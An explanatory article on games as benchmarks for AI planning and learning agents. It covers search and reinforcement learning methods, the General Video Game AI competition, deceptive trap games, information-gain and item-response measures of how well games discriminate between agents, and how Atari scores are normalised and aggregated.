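# Games as test-beds for AI agents: what makes a game a useful benchmark for planning and decision-making

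## What a game benchmark is and how agents play one

A game benchmark is a game, or a set of games, that researchers use to measure how well a computer program, called an agent, makes decisions. Researchers have long used chess and Go for this purpose. They also use Atari video games, the card game Hanabi, the strategy game StarCraft II and, since 2026, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The agent plays, the rules of the game determine its result, and researchers compare that result with those of other agents or people.

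Philosophers and game designers disagree about what counts as a game, but a working definition is enough here. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a game as "a rule-based formal system with a variable and quantifiable outcome" that an agent can influence by acting on full or partial knowledge of the situation. The paper adapts a definition by the game scholar Jesper Juul, which also required a player who exerts effort and cares about the result. It drops this requirement because a test of artificial intelligence cannot assume such a player.

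### The agent loop

Most software for this research runs the same loop. The game's state is its full situation at a given moment. The agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the state, and picks an action. The game then moves to a new state and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that records how well the agent is doing. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

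*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open-source library that reduces this loop to two commands. "Reset" puts the game in a starting state and returns the first observation. "Step" carries out one action and returns the next observation and the reward. The mathematical model behind the library is the partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of sets of states, actions and possible observations, and four functions. These functions give the probability of each starting state, the probability of each next state after a given action, the reward, and the observation that a state produces. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

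Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a small grid game, illustrates the loop. A wall with one locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in the same room as the key and has to reach a green square in the other. Five actions have an effect: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which operates the door. The agent observes a seven-by-seven view of squares, the direction it is facing and a sentence stating the task. Three numbers describe each square: the kind of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open (0), closed (1) or locked (2).

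Suppose the agent faces right, with the key on the next square and the locked door just beyond the key.

1. The agent picks up the key. The key disappears from the floor, and the reward is 0.
2. It moves forward one square and now stands directly in front of the door. The reward is again 0.
3. It toggles the door. The door's number changes from 2 to 0, and the reward is still 0.

Toggling first would have done nothing, because the action works only when the agent holds the key and faces the door. The agent then takes three steps forward, turns right and takes three more steps, reaching the green square on its tenth action. It earns a reward only at this point, equal to 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed), or 0.91 with a limit of 100 steps. An agent that arrived on the last step would earn 0.1, and one that ran out of steps would earn nothing.

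The game also shows why state and observation need separate names. In its largest version the grid is 16 by 16 squares, so the agent sees at most 49 of the 256 squares at once. The key and the door are always part of the state, but they may be missing from the observation. Researchers call this partial observability.

### Planning agents and learning agents

An agent can choose those ten actions in two ways. A planning agent chooses its moves by simulating possible futures while it plays. It needs a forward model, a simulator it can query to see what an action would lead to. In the key game, it would copy the current state, try "pick up, forward, toggle" in the copy, find that the door opens, and then make its first real move. A learning agent's behaviour comes from training on earlier play, and once trained it can act without simulating anything.

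*Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Gaina, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) notes that training is often expensive and that an agent trained on one game is unlikely to play another without substantial retraining. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) estimates that one training run of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, costs roughly $250,000 or more. Planning methods need no training run and can play a new game immediately if it has a forward model, but many games don't have one. The forward model must also be fast and easy to copy.

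The oldest planning method is tree search. The current state is the root of a tree, and each action is a branch leading to the state it produces. With five useful actions, the key game has 125 possible sequences of three moves and almost ten million of ten moves, so a program can rarely examine them all. Programs for two-player board games long relied on minimax search, which assumes that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the final choice. When the search stops before the game ends, a hand-written formula estimates who is ahead.

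Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can do without that formula. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, break each round of it into four phases. The program first walks down the part of the tree it has already built (selection) and adds a new state at the bottom (expansion). It then plays random moves from there to the end of the game (simulation). Finally it passes the result back to every state along the path (backpropagation). When time runs out, it plays the move with the best average result. The delicate part is selection, because the program has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. The usual rule, known as UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

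Q(s,a) + C × √(ln N(s) ÷ N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of action a in state s so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the program tried that action there, and C sets the weight of exploration. A common first choice for C is √2, with results scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose a state has 100 visits, and move A has averaged 0.6 over 80 tries and move B 0.5 over 20. With C = √2, the rule gives A about 0.94 and B about 1.18, so B receives the next simulation despite its lower average. As the program tries B more often, B's exploration bonus shrinks, and the rule keeps favoring B only if its average is high enough.

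Evolutionary planning, which researchers first applied to game playing in this form in 2013, works on whole sequences of actions. In the basic version that Gaina and colleagues describe, the program generates a few random sequences of equal length and runs each one through the forward model. It scores the final state as 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and otherwise as the game score scaled to lie between the two. It keeps the best sequences unchanged and creates the rest of the next generation from pairs of good sequences, copying each action from one parent or the other and changing a few at random. In the video games that Gaina and colleagues used, the program typically has 40 milliseconds to run this cycle. It then plays only the first action of the best sequence and begins again from the new state.

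Reinforcement learning is the usual way to build a learning agent. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman et al., 2016), the paper on Gymnasium's predecessor, states its aim as a high expected total reward per episode, reached in as few episodes as possible. Many algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. After every move, they shift that estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. In the key game, all estimates might start at zero. When the agent first reaches the green square by chance, the estimate for its last step rises. Over later episodes, this increase spreads back to the doorway, then to the toggle, and eventually to the key. Deep reinforcement learning stores such estimates in a neural network, which can generalise to states the agent has never encountered. Other algorithms directly adjust the agent's rule for choosing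 actions.

How an episode ends affects this calculation. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, when the agent reaches a state that ends the game, from truncation, when a time limit cuts the game off. After termination, the algorithm should count future reward as zero, but after truncation it should still estimate the reward that would have followed. If a car race terminates at the finish line, the best policy may be to cross it on course for a crash. If the race is only truncated there, training will favour a driver who could carry on.

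Planning and learning also combine well. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, joined MCTS to deep reinforcement learning.

### Language models as players

Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict how it continues, fit neither description neatly. Their training text may describe a game that they have never trained by playing, and they usually have no forward model to query. Any planning they do takes place in the text they produce before each move.

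A language model also needs software around it, called a harness, to pass it observations, keep its memory and carry out its actions. The harness can be very simple. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives models a prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and asks for an action in reply. Each frame is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The model's whole reply carries over to the next turn, so it can include notes for itself.

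Other researchers convert the picture into text. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), language models play a first-person shooter from a view drawn in keyboard characters, with digits that show distances. The paper's reasons are that these models handle text best and that a single 640 × 480 image would take up hundreds of tokens, the small units in which models process their input.

Minecraft, a game of gathering and building in an open world, allows a direct comparison of screenshots and text as ways to observe a game. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lets models request a screenshot and then press keys, click or turn the camera for up to 400 ticks of the game clock, about 20 seconds. One experiment paused the game while the model thought and varied only the observation, keeping the keyboard and mouse controls. On eight survival tasks scored out of 100, adding a text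 readout of facts such as position, health and inventory to the screenshots raised each of the four systems' averages by between 2.3 and 17.4 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.4 with screenshots alone, 38.6 with text alone and 55.8 with both. The other three systems did best with text alone. Each system played each task only once per setting, so the small differences mean little, but a gain of 17 points suggests that part of a model's score reflects how well it reads the screen.

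A model can also write a program that plays in its place. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tested 13 models on 16 games, and each finished script played ten times from different random starting conditions. The main obstacle was turning partial information about the screen into good sequences of decisions, more than recognising what the screen showed.

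### Why researchers chose games

Games have fixed rules, which are often short enough to fit into a few lines, as those of Go do. They also have built-in scoring, so researchers don't have to judge each performance, and the scores distinguish among weak agents as well as among strong ones. Games can also be repeated quickly. Schaul and colleagues mention a version of Super Mario Bros. that ran a couple of hundred games per second, and simple board games that ran millions. Experiments with physical robots are slower and have no built-in score.

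Human play provides a reference point for agents' performance. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game before adding it to the collection. Comparisons between people and agents are never perfectly fair, since a person with a mouse and a program with a direct data connection face slightly different tasks.

A good result on a game benchmark may still mean little. Researchers once argued that serious progress in chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, but in 2011 Schaul and colleagues judged that it had not.

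### Milestones, competitions and benchmarks

Part of the difficulty is how researchers use a game. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) distinguishes three uses. One is the milestone, a specific problem to be beaten under set conditions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a milestone by completing Pokémon, which took 406.5 hours over two attempts according to *SpeedrunBench* (2026). A milestone proves that something is possible, but usually only one expensive system has reached it, so researchers can't tell which parts of the system mattered.

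A competition compares many agents under the same rules, but its criterion for choosing a winner favours some approaches over others. If the organisers fix the time per move, the results are weak evidence of how the same agents would perform with more time.

Volz and Naujoks define a benchmark strictly, as a set of test cases that cover different kinds of challenge and show where an agent is strong or weak. It needs reference results, ideally from human players and from an agent that moves at random, and enough repetitions to average out luck, but it doesn't need a final ranking. They also acknowledge a risk in their own proposal, which is that researchers will fit their methods to the benchmark score if journals accept only papers that improve it. In everyday use, "benchmark" refers more loosely to almost any game with a fixed interface and a scoring rule.

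The field has broadly moved from single games towards collections of games. Chess was among the first milestones, and programmers worked on it from the 1960s until IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Backgammon, another early subject, introduced chance through dice. Researchers devised Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) for Go in 2006, ten years before AlphaGo.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) introduced the environment of that name, in which planning and learning agents can play hundreds of Atari 2600 games. The General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI) followed in 2014. It tests agents on games they have never seen, written in a special description language (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *General Video Game AI*). In 2017 researchers gained a public interface to StarCraft II, where players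 command many units at once, in real time, on a partly hidden map. The Hanabi challenge of 2019 uses a cooperative card game in which players see only the other players' cards (OpenSpiel, *Available games*). ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of new turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out even the goal for itself.

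## How much a game reveals about the agents that play it: the General Video Game AI games

Some games separate strong agents from weak ones, while others give every agent much the same result. The GVGAI framework is a good place to study this difference because researchers have run dozens of agents on more than a hundred of its games under the same rules. Its organisers were originally concerned with a different problem, which was that entrants to single-game competitions tended to tailor their programs to that one game. Perez-Liebana and colleagues give the example of a simulated car racing contest that ran for more than five years. The cars got faster, but their controllers relied more and more on engineering that was useless in other games. The organisers therefore kept their test games secret.

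### How the framework works

Each GVGAI game is a short text file in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). The file lists the game's objects and their properties, such as speed, and sets the conditions for winning and losing. It also gives the effect of each collision between two objects, including any change in score. For example, a key might disappear when the player's avatar touches it. The file assigns each object a text character, and a level is a grid of those characters. The games are simple two-dimensional arcade games and puzzles, many with an element of chance, and a designer can write a new one quickly. By 2018 the collection had 120 games for one player and 60 for two.

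The agent never sees this file. At each tick it receives the score, the position and resources of its own character, the positions of the other objects, and a record of past collisions. Object types are numbered but not named, so the agent has to work out whether objects of type 7 are rewards or enemies. It has at most six actions: four directions, "use", and "nil", which does nothing.

In the planning track, the agent can also query a forward model. It has one second to prepare before the game starts and then 40 milliseconds to choose each action. If it takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the game plays "nil" instead, and if it takes longer, the organisers disqualify it. The limit keeps the games running in real time, but it allows more planning in some games than in others. Bravi, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2018), in *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing*,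 note that an agent can make from hundreds to thousands of forward-model calls in 40 milliseconds, depending on the game. For their experiments, they fixed the number of calls instead of the time.

The organisers grouped games into sets of ten, with five levels per game. Entrants could practise on public sets and check their standing on a private validation set. A private test set, new for each event, determined the final ranking. For each test game, the organisers ordered the agents by win rate, then by score, then by length of play, and gave the top ten 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points. The agent with the most points over the ten games won. Even when every agent lost a game, the organisers still awarded all 101 points for it, based only on differences in score or length of play.

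The learning track, which began in 2017, gave agents no forward model. In the first edition, an agent had five minutes to practise on three levels of each game, then played the other two levels ten times each. In 2018, the organisers published the three games and two levels of each in advance, and let entrants train for as long as they liked. They kept three other levels of each game hidden for the test. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) describes this as difficult for reinforcement learning, which typically needs far more data than two levels provide.

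### Which methods won, and where

The organisers held eight single-player planning contests between 2014 and 2018. OLETS, a relative of MCTS that leaves out the random simulations, won in 2014. YOLOBOT, which won four of the later contests, uses an improved MCTS if the game involves chance. Otherwise it uses best-first search, which always extends the most promising line of play found so far. Return42, a winner in 2015, also chose its method according to whether the game involved chance, so agents that switched between methods won five of the eight contests. MaastCTS2, which won in 2016, used only tree search, with many refinements that together raised the win rate of the framework's sample MCTS agent by 17 percentage points over 60 games.

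Switching between methods helped because no method was best in every game. YBCriber, another winner in 2015, used a search that discards any state with nothing new in it. The simplest version of this search beat MCTS in many games but not in puzzles, which needed a more thorough version. In the two-player track, MCTS did better in cooperative games, and evolutionary planning did better in puzzles that require finding a particular long sequence of moves. The ranking also depended on how reliable the forward model was. When researchers made the model inaccurate, or had the game ignore some of the agents' choices, YOLOBOT and Return42 did very badly and the plain sample agents ranked highest.

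The time limit explains only part of the difficulty. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment that gave MCTS up to 30 times the usual budget. Its results improved only slightly, mostly because it lost less often rather than won more. The best agents won about half the time on a competition set, while versions of MCTS and evolutionary planning struggled to exceed a 25% win rate over all the single-player games.

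Learning agents did much worse. A basic reinforcement learning method won the 2017 learning track, and in 2018 the only two entries came from the same team. Deep reinforcement learning gave better results when researchers trained and tested it on the same level. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) trained three standard algorithms on eight games, for a million frames each, and the algorithms learned to play most of them. But planning agents did as well or better on six of the eight. On Seaquest, which involves a lot of chance, one learning algorithm scored almost twice as much as the best planner. The learning algorithms did badly in games that give no score before the end.

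### Games that mislead agents

These reversals suggest that a game can be hard for one agent and easy for another. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with VGDL games designed to exploit the weaknesses of known methods. In each game, the rewards lead an agent away from the best strategy. An agent with unlimited computing power would not be misled, because it could simulate every possible sequence of actions. Real agents take shortcuts, and the games target three common ones.

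A greed trap catches agents that look only a short way ahead. In SisterSaviour, the agent finds three hostages and some enemies. It earns 2 points for killing a hostage and 1 for rescuing one, but it can defeat the enemies, worth 14 points each, only after rescuing all three hostages. In Flower, a seed is worth nothing at first and up to 10 points if the agent lets it grow. In Invest, the agent can give up 3, 5 or 7 points and receive 8, 10 or 15 at a random later time.

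A smoothness trap works against agents that assume good plans resemble other good plans. In DeceptiZelda, the more valuable exit lies beyond a corridor of deadly enemies. Most plans that lead that way end in death, so an agent that samples only a few of them is likely to stop exploring in that direction. A generality trap works against agents that generalize from experience. In WaferThinMints, the first nine pieces of food earn a point each, and the tenth kills the player.

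Anderson and colleagues ran 36 agents, mostly past competition entries, ten times on each of 11 levels. For each level they set a target that an agent could reach only by avoiding the trap. Of the 360 attempts on each level, 14 reached the target in SisterSaviour, 4 and 13 in the two levels of DeceptiZelda, and 235 in WaferThinMints. The higher number in WaferThinMints fits the fact that tree search doesn't generalise from one state to another. When the designers added an exit to that game that won it immediately, the number fell to 48, because most agents took the win instead of collecting the points.

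No agent did well on every level, and none beat the others on all of them. In Butterflies, catching the butterflies too quickly lowers the score an agent can still reach. A plain greedy search, which came 33rd overall, reached the target there in 9 of its 10 attempts, while the top-ranked agent, IceLab, reached it in 2.

IceLab ranked first despite never having finished higher than tenth in the official contests, and several regular leaders dropped down the list. Anderson and colleagues warn that this may be partly because they ranked agents differently, by the number of levels on which each had reached the target at least once. Counting all successful attempts instead does change the order. IceLab stays first, with 64 out of 110, but YOLOBOT rises from fourth to joint second, with 55, while MH2015, third in the published ranking, has 31. With either count, a game's difficulty depends partly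 on which agent is playing it. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) extends the work to deep reinforcement learning agents, which had weaknesses of the same general kind.

### Floors and ceilings

Informativeness depends on the players in the same way. A game is informative about a group of agents if its results help identify which of them was playing. The results can't do this when every agent loses, which researchers call a floor effect, or when every agent wins, which they call a ceiling effect. One of the three games in the 2018 learning track had a floor effect. Every learning agent scored 0 on all three hidden levels, and so did an agent that moved at random.

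Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, adapted the framework for language models and compared them with planning agents on the same games. The models received the rules in plain English and the current state as a map of text characters. They had no forward model and, in the main experiment, no memory of earlier moves. Each model played each game 25 times. The table gives win rates for some of the nine language models and for three planning agents that came with the framework or won its contests.

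| Agent | Aliens | Boulderdash | RealSokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS (planning) | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| Sample MCTS (planning) | 100% | 28% | 0% |
| Sample evolutionary agent (planning) | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Aliens, a shooting game, does not show which of the three planning agents is best, since they all win every time, but it separates the language models well, with win rates from 0% to 80%. Boulderdash, a digging game with falling boulders, separates the planning agents, which won 4% to 56% of their attempts, but not the nine language models, which lost every attempt. In RealSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with levels by human designers, the planning agents won none of their attempts and most of the language models won almost none, though DeepSeek-r3.2 won 6 of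 25.

A collection can therefore contain many games and still produce few useful results. Li and colleagues first ran GPT-4o-mini on all 540 levels of the 118 games in their version, and it won no attempts on 477 of them. A slightly better or worse model would probably have failed on most of those levels too, so its win rate there would have looked the same. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and they may well have raised win rates above zero on some games and close to 100% on others.

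### Measuring information in bits

Most games lie between the floor and the ceiling, and comparing them requires a number. An early measure was the gap between a strong agent's result and a weak agent's. *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems* (Stephenson, Levine and colleagues, 2018) presents a measure that works for any number of agents. It estimates how much a game's result reduces uncertainty about which agent produced it.

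Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Guessing among n equally likely agents involves log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two agents and about 4.75 bits for 27. The calculation for one game has four steps.

1. Run every agent many times, and record its average result, μ, and the amount by which its results vary, σ. (Stephenson and colleagues refer to σ as a variance, but it plays the part of a standard deviation in their formula.)
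2. Take agent 1's average as the observed result, and work out how well each agent would explain it. The formula treats the noise as a bell curve, so the weight for agent 2 is

   exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² ÷ 2(σ₁ + σ₂)²) ÷ √(2π(σ₁ + σ₂)²)

3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights for all agents, including agent 1 itself. This gives a row of probabilities that add up to 1. Repeating the step with every other agent's average produces a square table, the confusion matrix.
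4. Calculate the uncertainty left in each row, −Σ p log₂ p, and average it over the rows. Subtract this average from log₂ n. The difference is the information gain, or mutual information, of the game.

Suppose two agents average 0.1 and 0.9, and each agent's results have noise of 0.1. The two noise terms add up to 0.2, so the denominator in the exponent is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The squared difference between the averages is 0.64, and 0.64 ÷ 0.08 = 8. The square roots are equal and cancel out, so the other agent's weight is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, relative to the right agent's 1. After the division in step 3, each row gives the right agent a probability of about 0.9997. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.004 bits, so the game provides 0.996 bits of information out of a possible 1.

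Now suppose the averages are 0.49 and 0.50. The squared difference is 0.0001, and the other agent's weight is 0.99875. Each row is split almost evenly, 0.5003 to 0.4997, and the information gain is less than a millionth of a bit. Averages of 0.3 and 0.7 would give about 0.47 bits. The gap matters only relative to the noise. If the two agents' results varied by 0.001 instead of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 would be enough to tell them apart almost perfectly.

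This is why Stephenson and colleagues rejected a simpler method, which sorts average results into bins and counts how many agents land in different bins. With bins 0.01 wide, averages of 0.49 and 0.50 would count as different outcomes, just as 0.1 and 0.9 would. With narrow enough bins, almost any single game would seem enough to tell every agent apart.

The measure can cover several games if the weights from each game are multiplied together before the division in step 3. If two games separate the same agents in the same way, the second adds little. The measure can also treat a game's win rate and score as if they came from two separate games, which assumes that the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. That is reasonable for two different games, but Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that it probably fails for the win rate and score of the same game.

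### Twenty-seven agents on 108 games

Stephenson and colleagues applied the measure to 27 agents, including many of the best past entries. The agents played 102 standard GVGAI games and six of the deceptive ones, under the competition's limit of 40 milliseconds per action. They completed 3,990,760 plays, or almost 1,370 for each pairing of agent and game.

Before calculating information gains, they correlated every pair of games and grouped the games into clusters to see which gave similar results. Most games had little in common by win rate, except for three clusters made up mostly of puzzles, such as Sokoban, which all require long-term planning. Another cluster had a weak negative correlation with the rest and contained games that are very hard or, like Invest, impossible to win.

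Most games resembled one another when compared by agents' scores, because designers usually award points for progress. The exceptions were three clusters of games that award points only near the end. Scores in these games had a strong negative correlation with scores in every game outside their own cluster, so agents that did well elsewhere tended to do badly in them. A competition that included several such games would have different winners.

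The games also differed widely in information gain. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, win rate provided 1.17 bits and score provided 1.14. Together they provided 1.89 bits, less than their sum of 2.31, because the two measures overlap. Invest's score provided 1.62 bits, the most of any game's score, but its win rate provided none because every agent always lost.

Stephenson and colleagues then built a small test set. They started with the most informative game and repeatedly added whichever game contributed most to those already chosen.

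| Games in the set | Game added | Total information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | freeway | 1.89 |
| 2 | invest | 3.08 |
| 3 | labyrinthdual | 3.82 |
| 4 | tercio | 4.23 |
| 5 | sistersavior | 4.41 |
| 6 | avoidgeorge | 4.54 |
| 7 | escape | 4.60 |
| 8 | whackamole | 4.64 |
| 9 | chopper | 4.67 |
| 10 | watergame | 4.68 |

The ten games together yield 4.68 of the possible 4.75 bits, and the first four yield almost nine-tenths. Freeway alone leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely agents, and Freeway and Invest together leave about as much as a choice among three. The list differs from the ten games with the highest individual information gain. Intersection ranked third on its own but was left out because it is so similar to Freeway. SisterSaviour was outside the individual top ten but came fifth because it separates agents that the first four games don't tell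 apart. Two of the first five choices were games that Anderson and colleagues had designed as traps.

### What the measure leaves out

Stephenson and colleagues recommend using the small set for early experiments, followed by fuller testing. The set depends on the agents and games they started with. With stronger agents, a game that all the earlier agents lost might become one of the most informative. They consider it meaningless to look for the "true" set of most discriminating games.

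A more serious problem is that the choice of games largely determines which agent wins. A standard matrix calculation on the data made it possible to pick sets of games that would make nearly any of the 27 agents the winner. Using all of the roughly 100 standard games doesn't remove the problem, because they are a small selection from all possible games and may favour some kinds of agent. Nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of all possible games, so nobody can say which agent is best at games in general.

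A game with high information gain can still be a poor test. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe attempts to generate games automatically by searching for rules that widen the gap between strong and weak agents. Most of the resulting games were interesting to play, but a few had lost their main challenge, such as one whose enemies could no longer hurt the player. Information gain also measures how clearly a game's results identify the agent playing, not how good that agent is, so a game in which the weakest agents reliably beat the strongest would have a high information gain.

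### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, a set of models from educational testing, addresses this last point. It assumes that each person who takes a test has an ability and that each question has properties of its own, and it estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, put agents in the place of the students and games in the place of the questions. In the version they used, the probability that an agent succeeds at a game is

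1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the game's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. For example, if a game has difficulty 1 and two agents have abilities 0 and 2, a discrimination of 2 gives them chances of 12% and 88%, and a few plays will probably show which agent is better. A discrimination of 0.2 gives them chances of 45% and 55%, and telling them apart takes many more plays. If the discrimination is negative, the weaker agent is more likely to succeed.

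Neither the agents' abilities nor the games' properties are known at the start, so the standard procedure begins with rough guesses at the abilities, such as the number of games each agent won. It fits the difficulty and discrimination of each game to those guesses, re-estimates the abilities from the fitted games, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used results from 28,175 plays of 49 games by 23 entries to the 2015 GVGAI competition. They counted an agent as successful at a game if it won at least as often as it lost. They also gathered published results for about 40 learning methods on 49 Atari games, where success meant matching or beating a human player's score.

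The model cannot estimate anything from a game on which every method gets the same result, so some games were dropped before fitting. All the methods fell short of the human score on seven Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, and all of them beat it on Krull. Eleven GVGAI games, some only in particular versions, were dropped for the same reason, including RealSokoban, which defeated all three planning agents in the tests by Li and colleagues.

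Of the remaining games, 37 of 41 on Atari and 148 of 154 GVGAI versions had positive discrimination. The others favoured weaker agents. Atari Tennis came out as the most difficult game of all, but its discrimination was −0.13, possibly because a player has to learn fairly elaborate behaviour before it wins any points, whereas a simple agent can avoid heavy losses by never serving. A game may be difficult because only the best agents succeed or because success has little to do with ability, so a difficult game is not necessarily a useful one.

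Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo advise benchmark designers to find out why a game has negative discrimination before removing it. The game may depend too much on luck, in which case removing it improves the benchmark, but it may also expose a weakness that the leading agents share, which removing it would hide. If the game is simply unlike the others, they suggest that adding more games of its kind might be better. Removing the deceptive games, for example, would make agents that fall for their traps rank too high.

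The estimates also need plenty of data. The highest discrimination among the GVGAI games was 123, effectively a vertical step, with every agent above a certain ability succeeding and every agent below it failing. With only 23 agents, such a clean split can arise partly by chance. As with information gain, the estimates depend on which agents are tested.

Item response theory places all agents on a single scale of ability, so it can show which games rank agents consistently with the overall ranking and how far ahead the winner is. The single scale is its main weakness for GVGAI, where puzzles and games with delayed scores favour different agents. Information gain does not assume that one agent is better than another overall, and it shows when two games provide the same information. It is therefore better for choosing a short, varied list of games, while item response theory is better for checking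 that the games on the list reward ability.

### What became of the competition

The planning contests ended in 2018. The learning track continued, but its two events in 2019 drew only two and three entries. A later revision of *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020) lists further editions in 2020 and 2021. The organisers' page, *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence (GVGAI)*, dates the project to 2013–2019 and names several successors, including Stratega, for strategy games, and the Tabletop Games Framework (TAG).

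Researchers have also used the games to test newer agents. Besides the tests by Li and colleagues, *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) defines its games in VGDL and runs them in the GVGAI framework. Its language models read the current state as a grid of object names. They also receive a description of the rules, which the competition's original entrants did not.

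## How scores and match results become a measure of progress: Atari and head-to-head play

After choosing informative games and running agents on them, researchers still have to turn dozens of scores or match results into a judgement about which agent is better and how much agents have improved over the years. Atari games have the longest record of attempts to do this with scores. Summaries of wins in two-player games have problems too, even though a win, unlike a score, means the same thing in every game.

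### Atari games as a common test

The Arcade Learning Environment runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, in an emulator. The agent receives the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours, and chooses one of 18 actions, which combine the joystick's nine positions with its single button. The reward is normally the change in the game's score since the last frame. The emulator can also save and restore a game, so planning agents can use it as a forward model, but most Atari research concerns learning agents.

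Atari games run at 60 frames per second, but agents usually choose an action only on every fourth frame and repeat it in between. This practice, known as frame-skip, makes learning easier. In the first experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used every fifth frame, and four later became the usual interval. Because of frame-skip, researchers can report the same amount of training as either 100,000 decisions or 400,000 frames.

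Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games and tested them on 50 others, so that nobody could tune a method to the games used to evaluate it. Later researchers applied this rule inconsistently. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that some chose their settings using the whole suite, and others tuned them separately for each game.

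Raw scores are not comparable across Atari games. A professional game tester averaged 14.6 points in Pong and 69,571 in Private Eye, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect performance in Private Eye.

### The human-normalised score

The usual remedy is to rescale each game's score so that random play is 0 and a human reference player is 1:

(agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists a standard set of reference scores. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, random play scores 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5. An agent that scores 16.1 is 14.4 points above random play, or 50% of the 28.8-point gap between the two.

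Researchers then have to combine the scores from different games. Suppose an agent's normalised scores on five games are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4. The mean and the median are both 0.8. If the last game is Breakout and the agent's raw score there rises from 42 to 400, its normalised score rises from 1.4 to 13.8. The median stays at 0.8, but the mean rises to about 3.3, well above the human reference, even though the agent still scores below that reference on three of the five games.

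The median has the opposite fault, because it can hide failure on individual games. If the agent could no longer play its two worst games at all, the median would still be 0.8. A third option is to cap each game's score at 1 before averaging, which gives no extra credit for beating the human reference. The capped mean reaches 1 only if the agent at least matches the reference on every game.

### From DQN to Agent57

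The first famous result came from DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) in 2015. It used the same network design and settings for every game, and learned from the screen, the list of actions and the score. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached over 75% of the human tester's level on more than half of the games.

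Over the next two years, researchers published many separate improvements to DQN. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil et al., 2017) combined six of them in a single agent. The agent reached a median score of 223% over 57 games after 200 million frames per game, and it matched DQN's best median after only 7 million. Hessel and colleagues put less weight on the mean because a few games, such as Atlantis, dominate it.

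Even strong agents failed completely on a handful of games, mostly ones where the first reward comes only after hundreds of actions. DeepMind's Agent57 was the first to beat the human reference on all 57 games. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, trained a family of 32 policies, some of which sought out new situations while others pursued points. A controller learned which policies to favour in each game and at each stage of training. Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion to pass it on the last, Skiing.

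| | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 52 | 51 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 94.3% | 89.9% |

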